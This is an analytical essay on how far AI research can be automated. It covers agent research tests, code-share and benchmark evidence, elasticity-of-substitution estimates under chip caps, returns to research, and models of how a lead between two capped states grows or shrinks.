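The companies' figures cover planning less than any other part of research, but one independent test examined it directly. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on the central questions of two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, but not yet made public, so the agents could not look up the answers. One question was how far developers can control the personas that language models adopt. The other was how to detect when a model that analyses tables of data is given data unlike its training data.

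Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 for model usage, separate credits for experiments and full web access. It could hand work to subagents and send drafts to AI reviewers. The original authors, who had spent months on the same questions, then graded the resulting papers as conference reviewers would.

On a scale from 1 (strong reject) to 6 (strong accept), the papers scored 2 and 1. The agents managed all the engineering, including repairing faulty GPU machines and running hundreds of experiments. They also reviewed the literature, and their first hypotheses resembled the authors' own. They made poor decisions about what to do with the results. The agent working on personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Both agents abandoned their most ambitious ideas within ten hours, based on small tests, and then presented weak negative results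 as findings.

The agents' own AI reviewer never accepted a draft, and it raised many of the objections that the human graders later made. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, without revisiting the design. Both finished with more than half of their $3,000 unspent. Kirgis and colleagues suggest that developers might improve agents by training them against a reviewer that reliably recognises bad research. However, they could not establish that the AI reviewers were reliable, because both papers deserved rejection and a reviewer that rejected everything would have performed just as well.

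The sample is small, with two questions and five runs, two of them pilots. The graders knew that AI had written the papers and had already answered the questions in their own way, which might have made them harsher. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the two tests with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's own agent software, and saw similar failures. They plan to try newer models, including Opus 5 and Fable 5. Their collaborators' predictions before the tests are a reason not to extrapolate in either direction. The median collaborator gave the agents a 30 percent chance of a weak accept or better, and nine of the eleven who answered expected engineering errors that the agents could not fix, but no such errors occurred.

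Agents do much better when a program can score their attempts. In one Anthropic project, agents proposed and tested ideas on an open problem in AI safety, how to train a strong model when only a weaker model is available to supervise it. The Institute for Progress reports a 97 percent improvement in performance for the agents, against 23 percent for two human researchers who had a similar amount of time, five to seven days. Two people are too few to show how good the human baseline was. The institute calls the project open-ended, but Kirgis and colleagues class it with the verifiable tasks, because the agents could measure the trained model's performance and keep whatever raised it. Given that difference, I see no contradiction between the two results.

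PostTrainBench, a 2026 benchmark by Rank and colleagues, tests AI agents on post-training, the further training that every developer has to do after a model's initial training to make it better at particular tasks. Agents have a fixed time to post-train small language models to do well on question-answering tests, and a program scores the result. Chan and colleagues cite the benchmark among the evidence that the best systems can complete AI research tasks that take experts hours to days. But the benchmark's designers chose the goal, the time limit and the measure of success, so a good score does not show that an agent could have chosen them.

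Companies already use agents for this step. In July OpenAI advertised that GPT-5.6 Sol had helped post-train a smaller model and saved its researchers several weeks. Kirgis and colleagues observe that OpenAI did not mention this contribution in the model's 81-page system card, so outsiders have little evidence for judging it.

How much these successes matter depends on how much of AI development consists of improving a known score. Kirgis and colleagues say nobody outside the companies knows this share. If most of it does consist of such work, agents with poor judgement could still speed a laboratory up considerably, and METR's estimate for Anthropic suggests this may be happening. If the largest advances come from choosing new directions, people who choose well remain scarce, and automation would not close a talent gap.

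### Code share, task length and benchmark scores

Anthropic reports that the AI-written share of its approved code rose from low single digits in January 2025 to more than 80 percent in May 2026. Its engineers' productivity may have risen much less than the fivefold gain this share might suggest. Redwood Research argued in an earlier post that even when AI writes 90 percent of the code, engineers probably become less than twice as productive, because AI makes it easy to produce a lot of code of very low value.

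The work left to people limits the gain from faster coding, as it does in Tadepalli's model, and Amdahl's law is the simplest version of that limit. If a share p of the work becomes s times as fast and the rest stays the same, the whole becomes

1 ÷ [(1 − p) + p ÷ s]

times as fast. Suppose coding takes half of a researcher's time and AI makes it ten times as fast. Research then goes 1 ÷ (0.5 + 0.05), or about 1.8 times as fast, and even instantaneous coding would only double it. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, Anthropic has met this limit in practice. As Claude wrote more code, human review became the constraint.

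Task length is also misleading because METR measures a model's time horizon on tasks that somebody has already picked, with success already defined. A good researcher might need only an hour to see that an experiment was too small to rule out an idea, but the agents in Kirgis and colleagues' test failed to see this. This is a problem for Tadepalli's estimate of the automated share, which assumes that AI can do every research task shorter than its horizon. Some short tasks may be among the last that AI learns to do.

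Benchmark scores have the same weakness, because they come from tasks with checkable answers. Chan and colleagues note that success on benchmarks can fail to raise productivity in real work. METR's doubling is in the growth of benchmark scores, so METR cautions that it might overstate the real improvement. It is still better evidence than the share of code or the length of tasks, because it measures the models that the research produced rather than the activity that went into them.

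### No measure of the gap between states

All of these measurements cover American companies or their models. METR studied Anthropic, the two companies studied themselves, and Kirgis and colleagues tested Claude and GPT. None of these studies measured how much AI research Chinese laboratories have automated, so they cannot show whether the United States or China is ahead, or by how much.

The capability gap between American and Chinese models is a poor measure of the gap in research automation. A Chinese company six months behind in capability could be further behind in automation if it had too few chips to run thousands of agents, or closer if a shortage of researchers had led it to automate more of the work. The Institute for Progress recommends that US intelligence agencies improve their collection and analysis of foreign AI development, which suggests that the US government's knowledge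 is incomplete too.

A Chinese version of Anthropic's index would not by itself allow a reliable comparison, because each company would be rating its own records with its own model. Kirgis and colleagues' method would be better suited to comparing the two countries. Researchers could give a Chinese and an American model the same unpublished question and the same budget, and the same experts could grade both papers without knowing which model wrote which. This would compare the models' research ability, but not how much each laboratory relies on them. It would also work only for models that outsiders can run, and METR's estimate of Anthropic's speed-up rested partly on models that only Anthropic could run.

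## Does more research labour speed progress when chips are fixed?

METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress has doubled is for a company that can buy more chips as it runs more agents. A state under a chip cap would have to run its extra agents on chips taken from its experiments. Those agents could still speed up research a great deal if good judgement and small tests can replace many large experiments, but most of them would be waiting for chips if every new idea needs a large experiment.

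In economics, the elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input can replace another. Much of the dispute over automated research under fixed compute is about the value of σ.

### A hundred times the labour

The usual formula is the constant-elasticity production function. For research effort F, experiment compute K and research labour L, it is

F = [γ × K^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ) × L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1)),

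where γ, between 0 and 1, is the weight on compute. When σ is exactly 1 the formula becomes K^γ × L^(1−γ). Above 1, plentiful labour can make up for scarce compute without limit. Below 1, each input limits the other.

State B from the earlier sections has 1,000 human researchers and gains 100,000 automated ones, so its labour rises about a hundredfold. If its experiment compute stays the same and labour and compute have equal weight, research effort rises by a factor of 10 at σ = 1 (the square root of 100), 3.7 at σ = 0.7, and only 2 at σ = 0.5. The table extends the calculation to other workforces and includes σ = 0.83, which one side of the debate treats as a plausible lower bound.

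| σ | 10 times the labour | 100 times | 10,000 times | Limit with unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.7 | 2.4 | 3.7 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 0.83 | 2.8 | 6.0 | 15 | 32 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | 100 | none |

For any σ below 1, effort can never exceed (1/γ)^(σ/(1−σ)) times its starting level, where γ is the weight on compute. At σ = 0.83, raising γ from a half to two-thirds lowers this limit from 32 to about 8.

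Progress speeds up proportionally less than research effort rises, because some work is duplicated and ideas may become harder to find as software improves. Under Gan's square-root rule, a tenfold rise in effort would make progress about 3.2 times as fast, and a 3.7-fold rise would make it less than twice as fast.

### Four companies and two opposite answers

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure σ for AI research itself. They gathered headcounts, wages, compute prices and training compute for OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. That gave them 27 observations, each covering one company in one year.

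The method relies on prices. A company that wants a given amount of research at the lowest cost will use more compute per researcher when compute gets cheaper relative to wages. If wages rise 1 percent relative to the price of compute, the company raises its compute per researcher by σ percent.

Compute became much cheaper over the decade, and the companies increased their compute per employee by more than the price change alone would imply. This gives a σ of 2.58 (standard error 0.34). With that σ and equal weights, State B's hundredfold workforce would multiply research effort by about 35.

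Whitfill and Wu then replaced compute with the number of experiments a company can run at the scale of its largest models, calculated as research compute divided by training compute. Models grew so quickly that the price of one such experiment rose faster than wages. Companies still spent a growing share of their money on experiments, as they would if researchers could not replace them. The estimated σ is −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. A negative σ is impossible in the model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra researchers do not speed progress unless the number of large experiments also rises.

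The two versions differ on whether useful experiments must grow with the largest training runs. If a test on a model one-thousandth the size of the largest reliably predicts results at full size, a company can run a thousand useful tests with the compute of one full-size test. The second version accounts for this with a multiplier, which does not change the estimate of σ if it is fixed. But automated researchers might be better than people at extrapolating from small tests, which would give a state more useful experiments from the same chips. A capped state could also train smaller models, and experiments at that scale would take less compute, but any given algorithm would then produce a less capable model.

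The data are too weak to choose between the versions. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was one-third of training compute for every company in every year, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. An error in this ratio would not affect σ if the true ratio was constant, but if it changed over time, both estimates could be wrong. The assumption also fixes the number of frontier experiments, so the second estimate depends on changes in headcounts and prices and hardly at all on how companies used their research chips. Even the ratio for 2024 is uncertain. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an Epoch AI estimate that final training runs took only 10 percent of OpenAI's research and development compute that year and experiments took the other 90 percent.

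The first estimate is also not very stable. It falls to 1.49 when the sample starts in 2020, and to 0.89 when Whitfill and Wu calculate compute prices differently. They describe the results as qualitatively similar in every test, but 0.89 is below 1, unlike the original estimate. The second estimate stays between −0.77 and 0.13 throughout, but much of that stability follows from the one-third assumption.

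In their model, if σ is above 1, software progress can become self-accelerating on fixed chips when the returns to research are high enough. If σ is below 1, self-acceleration requires ideas to become easier to find so quickly that a constant number of human researchers would set it off without any AI help, which Whitfill and Wu find implausible.

### The argument over compute bottlenecks

Before anyone had estimated σ for AI research, people debating the question used values from other industries. Epoch AI's researchers cited an estimate of 0.7 for labour and capital in American manufacturing. They argued that at this value, an acceleration driven by software alone would die out before efficiency had improved tenfold. They acknowledged that nobody had a good estimate for AI research, but thought that inputs limit one another in most of the economy and probably in AI research too.

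*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a research note by Tom Davidson of the research organisation Forethought, quotes this argument and replies to it. The note puts economic estimates of the elasticity of substitution at roughly 0.45 to 0.87. With equal weights on labour and compute, these imply that unlimited research labour could make software progress between 2 and 100 times as fast as today. Davidson thinks a limit below 10 times today's speed is implausible, and a limit below 30 somewhat so, because an unlimited supply of superhuman researchers could optimise every part of the software, design better experiments and stop failing ones early. He bases this judgement partly on conversations with AI researchers, and accepts that a sceptic could simply believe in a low limit.

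He also questions how far factory data apply to AI research. The studies mostly observe changes of about twofold in the ratio of labour to capital, whereas automating research could change it by a factor of many thousands. They also measure the effect of adding workers, so they cannot capture the gains if automated researchers become smarter and faster as well as more numerous. Forethought cites a survey of eight AI researchers whose median guess was that replacing every researcher with one as good as the best employee would make progress six times as fast.

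Estimates of σ also tend to be higher over longer periods, possibly because firms take years to reorganise production around an abundant input. Davidson suggests that fast automated researchers could reorganise in days or weeks. This may be optimistic, since a reorganised laboratory would still have to wait for its training runs to finish.

The sharpest disagreement is over how much compute experiments need. Davidson argues that compute matters to research only because experiments use it. If better software halves the compute that an experiment needs, a state can run twice as many experiments on the same chips. If the same software also doubles the number of automated researchers, both inputs double. In the formula above, this doubles research effort whatever the value of σ, so the bottleneck would disappear.

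Sceptics doubt that it does, because the experiments that matter are close in size to the largest training runs. Better software doesn't let developers run more of these experiments, because they use the efficiency gains to train stronger models. Forethought replies that this argument wrongly implies that algorithmic progress should have slowed over the past ten years. The largest training runs grew faster than the world's stock of compute in that time, so the number of near-frontier experiments the world could run fell, but algorithmic progress did not slow down.

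That reply holds only if the progress came from research. If much of it came from training bigger models, a decade of growing compute is weak evidence of what would happen under a cap.

Davidson guesses that σ is between 0.83 and 1. Forethought's earlier paper, *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), assumed a σ of 1 and argued that feedback loops could overcome diminishing returns. Davidson gives a 10 to 40 percent chance that software could raise effective training compute (compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms) at least 100,000-fold in under a year on fixed hardware. Smaller changes would also matter for a treaty. Across his range for σ, State B's hundredfold workforce raises research effort by 6 to 10 times, which is worrying even without a 100,000-fold improvement.

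### Algorithms that need large training runs

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) investigated whether past progress came from bigger models. They started from an earlier estimate that better algorithms cut the compute needed to train a language model to a given standard by a factor of 22,000 between 2012 and 2023. They then removed improvements one at a time from a small modern model and measured how much more compute it needed. Most of the improvements saved less than half the compute. Together, the tested improvements cut compute by a factor of 7.9 relative to a model design from before 2017, far less than the 21.7 obtained by multiplying the separate gains. After adding published estimates for improvements they did not test, they could account for a factor of less than 100 at small scale.

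Gundlach and colleagues found the missing gains when they varied the scale of training. The Transformer, the design behind almost all current language models, replaced an older design called the LSTM from 2017 onwards. The LSTM needed about 8 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach a low standard of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a higher one. Gundlach and colleagues estimate by extrapolation that it would need about 350 times as much at the scale of 2023 training runs. A better rule for dividing training compute between a larger model and more data adds a further factor of 3.7. On a logarithmic scale, these two changes make up 88 percent of the gains they could reconstruct.

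A state under a chip cap would keep the gains its current training runs already deliver, but it could lose a source of apparent progress. Gundlach and colleagues illustrate this with a series of increasingly large models that share the same design. The design seems to become about 63 percent more efficient each year relative to the LSTM, because its advantage grows with scale, but it does not improve relative to an ordinary Transformer. The apparent 63 percent annual gain would end once a cap stopped training runs from growing. Gundlach and colleagues therefore expect that limits on compute, including regulatory ones, could substantially slow algorithmic progress. They add that researchers with little compute may fail to notice an idea that helps only at large scale.

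The study's largest test models had 29 million parameters, thousands of times fewer than a frontier model, so the 2023 figures depend on a long extrapolation. The study also stops at 2023 and covers only the initial training of models, so it leaves out reinforcement learning and later reasoning models.

Cunningham and colleagues accept that past progress favoured large scale, and an appendix explores what this could mean when compute is fixed. Forecasters usually assume that capability is algorithmic quality (A) multiplied by training compute (T), so better algorithms always help. In an extreme alternative, capability is the smaller of A and T, multiplied by T. If T is fixed at 100, raising A from 10 to 100 raises capability from 1,000 to 10,000, but raising A further does nothing. Automated researchers could then keep finding better algorithms that the state had too few chips to use.

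They also suggest that history might mislead, because companies with growing stocks of chips looked for algorithms that would work well at large scale and had little reason to look for others. Researchers under a permanent cap might look for algorithms that get more out of small runs, as some academic laboratories do now. Nobody has observed a leading company doing research under a binding long-term cap, so the strength of this effect is a guess.

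### How much compute past discoveries needed

Barnett (2025), a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, studied how much computation algorithmic discoveries require. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* lists 36 innovations that the developers of two leading open models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, used in pre-training, the main initial phase of training. For each one, Barnett estimated the computation used in the original experiments and the power of the hardware that ran them. He then counted how many of the innovations would have been possible under various hypothetical caps.

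A cap equal to the compute used to train GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, would have ruled out only about half of the 36 algorithmic innovations studied, as would a cap of eight H100 chips. Nine of the 36 used negligible computation because they were faster ways of doing the same mathematics and needed no full training run to check. The Transformer came from experiments on one machine with eight graphics chips, whose combined speed was less than a tenth of a single H100's.

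The Transformer accounts for 72 percent of the gains that Gundlach and colleagues reconstructed, again on a logarithmic scale. So the most valuable idea of the period took little compute to find, although most of its value appeared only when companies trained much larger models. This suggests that a strict cap would do more to reduce the benefit of such a discovery than to prevent it.

Barnett's figures could be too high or too low. They leave out failed experiments, much of the later work that confirmed the ideas at larger scale, and any innovations that companies kept secret. Researchers under a cap would also have used compute more sparingly, so some innovations that the figures place above the cap might still have been possible.

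The compute behind a typical innovation has been growing about 2.5-fold a year. If that continues, Barnett expects the median innovation in 2028 to need about 1,000 H100s and 10^24 operations, or about 12 days of work at the chips' theoretical top speed. A state with 200,000 chips for experiments could run 200 such projects at once. A national cap of a million chips would therefore limit how many ideas a state could test, but would put few individual ideas out of reach. Barnett concludes that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically, and that governments would need to combine them with other measures such as legal restrictions.

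### When does the loop speed up?

Research effort can rise a great deal without starting a self-reinforcing loop. Whether a loop starts depends on the returns to research effort, r. Ho and Whitfill, writing for Epoch AI, define r as the number of times software efficiency doubles each time research input doubles, so r is 2 if doubling research input quadruples efficiency.

Ignoring experiment compute and duplicated work for now, suppose AI does all the research and each doubling of software efficiency doubles the number of automated researchers. If r is 0.5, each doubling of efficiency takes four times as much research as the one before, but the workforce is only twice as large, so each doubling takes twice as long and progress keeps slowing. If r is 2, each doubling takes only about 1.4 times as much research, so the doubled workforce finishes it in about 70 percent of the time and progress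 speeds up. If r is exactly 1, doublings come at a constant rate.

To estimate r, Ho and Whitfill compared software progress with the number of published papers in computer vision, reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and language models. Their central estimates are above 1 in all three fields and highest for language models. The uncertainty is large, and they describe their range as extending both above and below the threshold of 1.

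They also tried a measure based on OpenAI's inputs since late 2022. They put growth in compute at about 3.7-fold a year, growth in staff at 2.3-fold and growth in software efficiency at threefold. They give compute a weight of about two-thirds, because companies spend roughly that share of their research money on it. Taking natural logarithms of the growth rates,

r = 1.1 ÷ (0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85) ≈ 0.96.

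This is close enough to 1 that small errors in the inputs could put it on either side.

All these estimates apply when compute and labour grow together, but under a cap only labour grows. If σ is 1 and compute has a weight of two-thirds, Ho and Whitfill calculate that r should be multiplied by one-third, the weight of labour. This puts all their estimates below 1, with the OpenAI figure dropping to about 0.32. At that value, if researchers never duplicated each other's work, each doubling of efficiency would take about 1.6 times as long as the last. If σ is below 1, they conclude that fixed compute stops the loop whatever the value of r.

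The threefold cut assumes that better software adds automated researchers without adding useful experiments, which is the same point on which Epoch's researchers and Davidson disagree. If better software also reduces the compute needed per experiment, and does so as fast as it adds researchers, both inputs grow and the original r applies. A state's prospects under a cap would then depend on whether r is slightly above or slightly below 1, and these data are not enough to settle that.

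There are also good reasons to distrust the inputs. As a measure of research input, papers on language models leave out ideas from elsewhere in AI, and OpenAI's headcount leaves out the academic research the company relied on. Ho and Whitfill think that including academia would probably raise r, because academic staff and compute have grown more slowly. They also had only average rates of software progress, so they had to assume that progress was steady. The model comes from studies of whole economies, where research inputs grow by a few percent a year, but automation could multiply them by thousands.

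### Is the loop already strong enough?

Cunningham and colleagues bring these pieces together in a test of whether AI progress could keep accelerating with no further growth in human labour or compute. Their condition multiplies three quantities, and the product has to exceed 1:

return to research effort × gain in research effort from better AI × gain in AI capability from better algorithms.

The first quantity is essentially r, which they set at 1 because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both grown about threefold a year. They measure capability in points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, and estimate the third quantity at 6.5 from the historical relationship between compute and scores. The loop can therefore sustain itself only if one extra point makes research at least about 15 percent (1 ÷ 6.5) more productive.

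Cunningham and colleagues estimated the actual gain by comparing Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. Studies at the start of that period found no clear gain from AI on engineering tasks. By 2026, Anthropic's staff reported that Claude made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain spread over 16 points is about 9 percent per point, well below the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, so the true gain is probably even smaller.

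The result is less secure than the gap between 9 and 15 percent suggests. They also cite an estimate that algorithms improve tenfold a year when gains made after pre-training are included. That figure would double the first quantity and lower the threshold to about 7 percent, which the reported gain already exceeds. The gain is also rising. In Anthropic's October polls, staff put their productivity at 12 times normal, which over 16 points would be about 17 percent per point. But the polls are very weak evidence, as METR warned, and the internal model they concerned is presumably more than 16 points ahead of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which would make the gain per point smaller. I take the calculation as evidence that the loop was probably not self-sustaining by mid-2026, and as poor evidence about 2027.

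The loop could also pass the threshold for a while and then weaken. Suppose training involves two steps that each take half the compute, and AI is good at improving only one of them. Even if AI cut that step's compute to zero, training would be only twice as efficient, and further progress would depend on the other step. Cunningham and colleagues call such a temporary acceleration a growth spurt.

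Their calculation leaves out the loop in which better AI earns more revenue, which pays for more compute, which produces better AI. This loop could help an uncapped company reach self-sustaining acceleration even if its research loop were too weak to cause it alone. A capped state could still spend the extra revenue on data and staff, but it could not buy more chips.

### How a capped state should divide its chips

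A state that wants the most research effort from a fixed stock has to choose how many chips run experiments and how many run automated researchers. Leave human researchers and the training of new models aside for now. Let C be the number of chips available for research, s the share that runs experiments, and n the number of researchers per chip. When σ is 1, research effort is

(s × C)^γ × [n × (1 − s) × C]^(1−γ) = C × n^(1−γ) × s^γ × (1 − s)^(1−γ).

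Only the last two factors depend on s. Their product is greatest when γ ÷ s = (1 − γ) ÷ (1 − s), so s = γ. Each use should therefore get a share of the chips equal to its weight in the function. With Ho and Whitfill's weight of two-thirds on compute, a state with 300,000 research chips should give 200,000 to experiments and 100,000 to automated researchers.

The weight comes from an economic result that Cunningham and colleagues set out. A company that minimises its costs spends on each input in proportion to how much that input contributes. If companies misjudge what their researchers or experiments are worth, their spending reflects only what they believe the weights to be. These companies were also mostly paying people, and the weights might change once AI does most of the work.

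Small errors in how a state splits its chips between experiments and automated researchers reduce research effort only slightly. An even split would achieve 94 percent of the best possible effort, and putting nine chips in ten into experiments would achieve 82 percent. However, putting nine in ten into automated researchers would achieve only 39 percent.

Under the formula, halving C halves research effort. Restoring it only by running more researchers per chip would require n^(1/3) to double, so n would have to rise eightfold. At the 3.2-fold annual improvement in Tadepalli's main source, that would take about 21 months, compared with seven months to restore the headcount. Software that also let experiments use less compute would reduce that time.

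Human researchers affect how a state should divide its chips when each automated researcher needs many of them. Suppose the state has 5,000 people and the same 300,000 chips. Moving a chip from experiments to automated research speeds progress only if n, the number of researcher-equivalents per chip, exceeds γ × 5,000 ÷ [(1 − γ) × 300,000], which is one-thirtieth. As long as one researcher-equivalent needs more than 30 chips, the state should use all its research chips for experiments. With only 1,000 people, human labour is scarcer, so the state should start automating as soon as a researcher-equivalent needs fewer than 150 chips. At the rough estimate of one researcher per chip that OpenAI's spending suggests, the state would be well past the threshold in both cases.

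If σ is not 1, the best split of chips between automated researchers and experiments changes as software improves. Suppose labour and experiments have equal weights, a state starts with an even split, and the number of researchers each chip can run rises a hundredfold. At σ = 0.5, the best share of chips for running researchers falls from 50 percent to about 9 percent, because the state now has plenty of labour and too few experiments. At σ = 2, the best share rises to 99 percent.

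Companies' choices could in principle show which case is closer to the truth. Cunningham and colleagues quote OpenAI's statement in July 2026 that the share of its research compute running internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. OpenAI seems to find it increasingly worthwhile to use chips for research labour. But we would expect a large increase at any value of σ, because the agents had also become much more capable and the share started from a very low base.

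## Does automation narrow the gap between two equally capped states or widen it?

A state can divide its chips well and still fall behind if its rival gets more from the same number of chips. Suppose State A has 4,000 human researchers and State B has 1,000. If each adds 100,000 automated researchers, at one per chip, the ratio between their workforces falls from 4 to about 1.03.

If State A alone then learns to run two automated researchers per chip, the ratio returns to about 2. Hardly any of that gap comes from people, since swapping the states' human workforces would lower the ratio only from 2.02 to 1.93. Before automation the gap came from talent. Now it comes from software, and the chip cap limits neither.

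### How much automation it takes to level the states

These calculations hold only when AI can do nearly every research task. The table applies Tadepalli's formula, which also covers partly automated research, to the same two states.

| Share of research tasks AI can do | State A's research capacity relative to State B's, one researcher per chip in both | The same, with two per chip in State A |
|---|---|---|
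| 0% | 4 | 4 |
| 50% | 3.6 | 3.8 |
| 90% | 1.4 | 2.5 |
| 99% | 1.03 | 2.0 |

When AI can do half the tasks, State B has closed very little of the gap. Most of the narrowing happens as that share rises from 50 to 90 percent. On Tadepalli's figures, software progress alone would take a capped state from 50 to 92 percent in about 19 months. A government that signed a cap because it expected automation to make up for its shortage of researchers could therefore wait a long time for the benefit, then get most of it quickly.

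The two states may also automate different shares of their research. If State B's AI can do 99 percent of the tasks and State A's only 90 percent, State B has a capacity of 101,000 and State A has 97,000, even though State B has a quarter as many people.

A twofold lead in labour would make State A's software progress about 23 percent faster, on the median assumption for research on fixed chips in Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025). Progress does not double because researchers duplicate one another's work and share a limited supply of experiment compute. On the same assumption, the original fourfold lead in people made State A about 52 percent faster. So automation has reduced State A's advantage in speed, even though State A has the better model. But the advantage may now compound, since faster progress gives State A better models, which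 give it more researchers per chip.

### Six months behind on the same path

The supplement to Chan and colleagues' paper contains a model of this feedback for a single developer that has fully automated its research. Let Q be the quality of the developer's software. Then

dQ/dt = c × Q^(1 + λ − β),

where c is a constant, λ measures how strongly progress responds to more research labour, and β measures how quickly ideas become harder to find as software improves. Labour does not appear separately because the number of automated researchers rises in proportion to Q. When λ is greater than β, which is the same as r being above 1, each doubling of quality takes less time than the one before.

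Chan and colleagues set λ at 1.40 and β at 1.01, the averages of Ho and Whitfill's central estimates for three fields of AI. The first doubling takes 4.5 months, and each later one takes about 76 percent as long as the one before it. After roughly a year and a half, progress is ten times as fast as at the start.

Suppose the same equation describes two states that have equal chips and exchange no ideas. State A automates its research at month 0. State B does so at month 6, starting from the software quality State A had at month 0, and then follows the same path. The table shows State A's software quality divided by State B's.

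| λ − β | Month 6 | Month 12 | Month 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| +0.39 (r above 1) | 2.6 | 4.9 | 10 |
| 0 (r equal to 1) | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| −0.39 (r below 1) | 2.4 | 1.9 | 1.8 |

State B is exactly six months behind State A in every cell, whatever r is, because the pace of progress depends only on current quality. The ratio changes because it measures how much State A improved during the last six months. It grows if State A is speeding up and shrinks, to about 1.4 by the end of the third year, if State A is slowing down. Gan also treats the capability gap separately from the time lag, since a given lag corresponds to a fixed gap only when progress has a constant speed.

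*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes a dominance doctrine, held by some people who think superintelligence is near and controllable. They conjecture that once AI systems do the research, any gap between the leader and everyone else "could only grow over time", and at an accelerating rate. In the two-state model, this holds for the ratio if r stays above 1, but the time lag never grows. If r is below 1, the conjecture fails on both measures.

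The top row probably exaggerates the speed of the divergence. A λ of 1.40 means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the pace of progress, although duplicated work is usually expected to make the gain less than double. Historical data give a better estimate of the ratio of λ to β than of either number alone. With the same r but Forethought's λ of 0.6, the ratio between the two states still grows, but much more slowly, reaching 2.6 at month 6, 3.1 at month 12 and 3.4 at month 15.

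This arithmetic is illustrative and leaves out a great deal. It assumes that State B makes no progress before month 6 and cannot copy State A's methods. It also assumes that neither state has human researchers, waits for training runs or runs short of chips for experiments, that software can improve without limit, and that both states use their chips equally well. If State B ran at only 80 percent of State A's speed on the same chips, it would reach State A's month-12 level nine months late instead of six, and the lag would keep growing.

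The calculation also starts from today's pace of progress, but Forethought expects full automation to begin with a jump in that pace, by a factor of 2 to 32 with a median of 8. An eightfold jump would shorten State A's first doubling from 4.5 months to about 17 days. With r equal to 1, State A's software would then be about 1,600 times as good as State B's when State B started six months later. Even with r well below 1, the ratio would be 42 at month 6, though it would fall to about 4 by month 12. For a state six months behind, the size of the jump therefore matters at least as much as whether progress accelerates afterwards.

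### The same states with experiments included

Chan and colleagues leave experiment compute out of their equation for simplicity, although they expect r to be lower when compute is fixed.

Forethought corrects for this in much the same way as Ho and Whitfill, multiplying λ by α, the weight of labour in research, so returns become λα ÷ β. It sets α at 0.5. Applying that to Chan and colleagues' figures gives returns of 0.69 and changes λ − β from +0.39 to −0.31. If the first doubling still takes 4.5 months, the ratio between the two states is 2.4 at month 6, 2.0 at month 12 and 1.9 at month 15. With the same states, chips and lag as in the top row of the table, the gap now narrows.

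With these values of λ and β, the gap widens only if labour's weight is above 0.72, and Ho and Whitfill's weight is one-third. If better software also cuts the compute that each experiment needs, as Forethought argues in some of its work, the full λ applies again and the states diverge.

Forethought's own estimate of the adjusted returns is higher, with a median of 1.2 and a range from 0.4 to 3.6. It starts from an Epoch AI finding that the efficiency of training computer vision models doubled about 1.4 times for each doubling of researchers. Forethought doubles this to 2.8 because it expects more efficient training to yield smarter models, which would help research more than extra copies would. Improvements made after initial training raise the figure to 4. Holding experiment compute fixed lowers it to 3, and holding the scale of hardware fixed lowers it to 1.7, because researchers can no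 longer look for algorithms that work only at larger scales. Forethought then lowers it to 1.2 to account for the easy improvements that developers will have used up by the time they automate research.

The doubling for smarter models is the most disputable step. Forethought bases it on small machine-learning experiments, which suggest a factor of 1.7, and on studies of human productivity, which suggest 2.5. Without the doubling, returns would be about 0.6 and the gap between the two states would narrow. An appendix that counts only gains in running efficiency estimates returns between 1 and 2, but it leaves out the main estimate's reductions for fixed compute and fixed hardware scale.

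At Forethought's median, progress would accelerate only slightly. Its pace would rise by about 3.5 percent each time software doubled, so software would have to double about 20 times for the pace to double. Tadepalli's central estimate for gains in running efficiency is 1.07, which is even closer to the threshold, with a 95 percent interval from 0.45 to 2.52. Both central estimates put the two states near the middle row of the table, where the ratio stays about constant, but both intervals are wide enough to allow either of the other rows.

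### How long each round of research takes

When r is above 1, Chan and colleagues' equation gives an impossible result. With their values, software quality becomes infinite at about month 19, and the ratio between the two states grows without limit just before then. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) traces this result to an assumption that improvement is continuous. In practice, AI research proceeds in rounds, like the work in Trammell's robot factory.

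Ord calls the length of one round the generation time, and proves that it controls whether growth can become infinite in a finite time. This would take infinitely many rounds, so the generation times must shrink fast enough to have a finite sum. If the first round lasts one year and each later round lasts half as long as the one before, the total never exceeds two years. If the rounds last one year, half a year, a third, a quarter and so on, the total grows without limit, and growth cannot become infinite in a finite time, however large the improvement per round. The same is true of any process whose rounds have a minimum length.

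Ord thinks there is very likely a minimum time that each round of improvement can take. Some feedback loops take seconds, such as an AI system rewriting the software that directs its own work, but they improve only a small part of the system and probably stop producing gains quickly. Developing better pre-training methods takes months, and developing a successor to today's most advanced chip-making machines would take decades. Automation could shorten each of these a lot without bringing any of them near zero.

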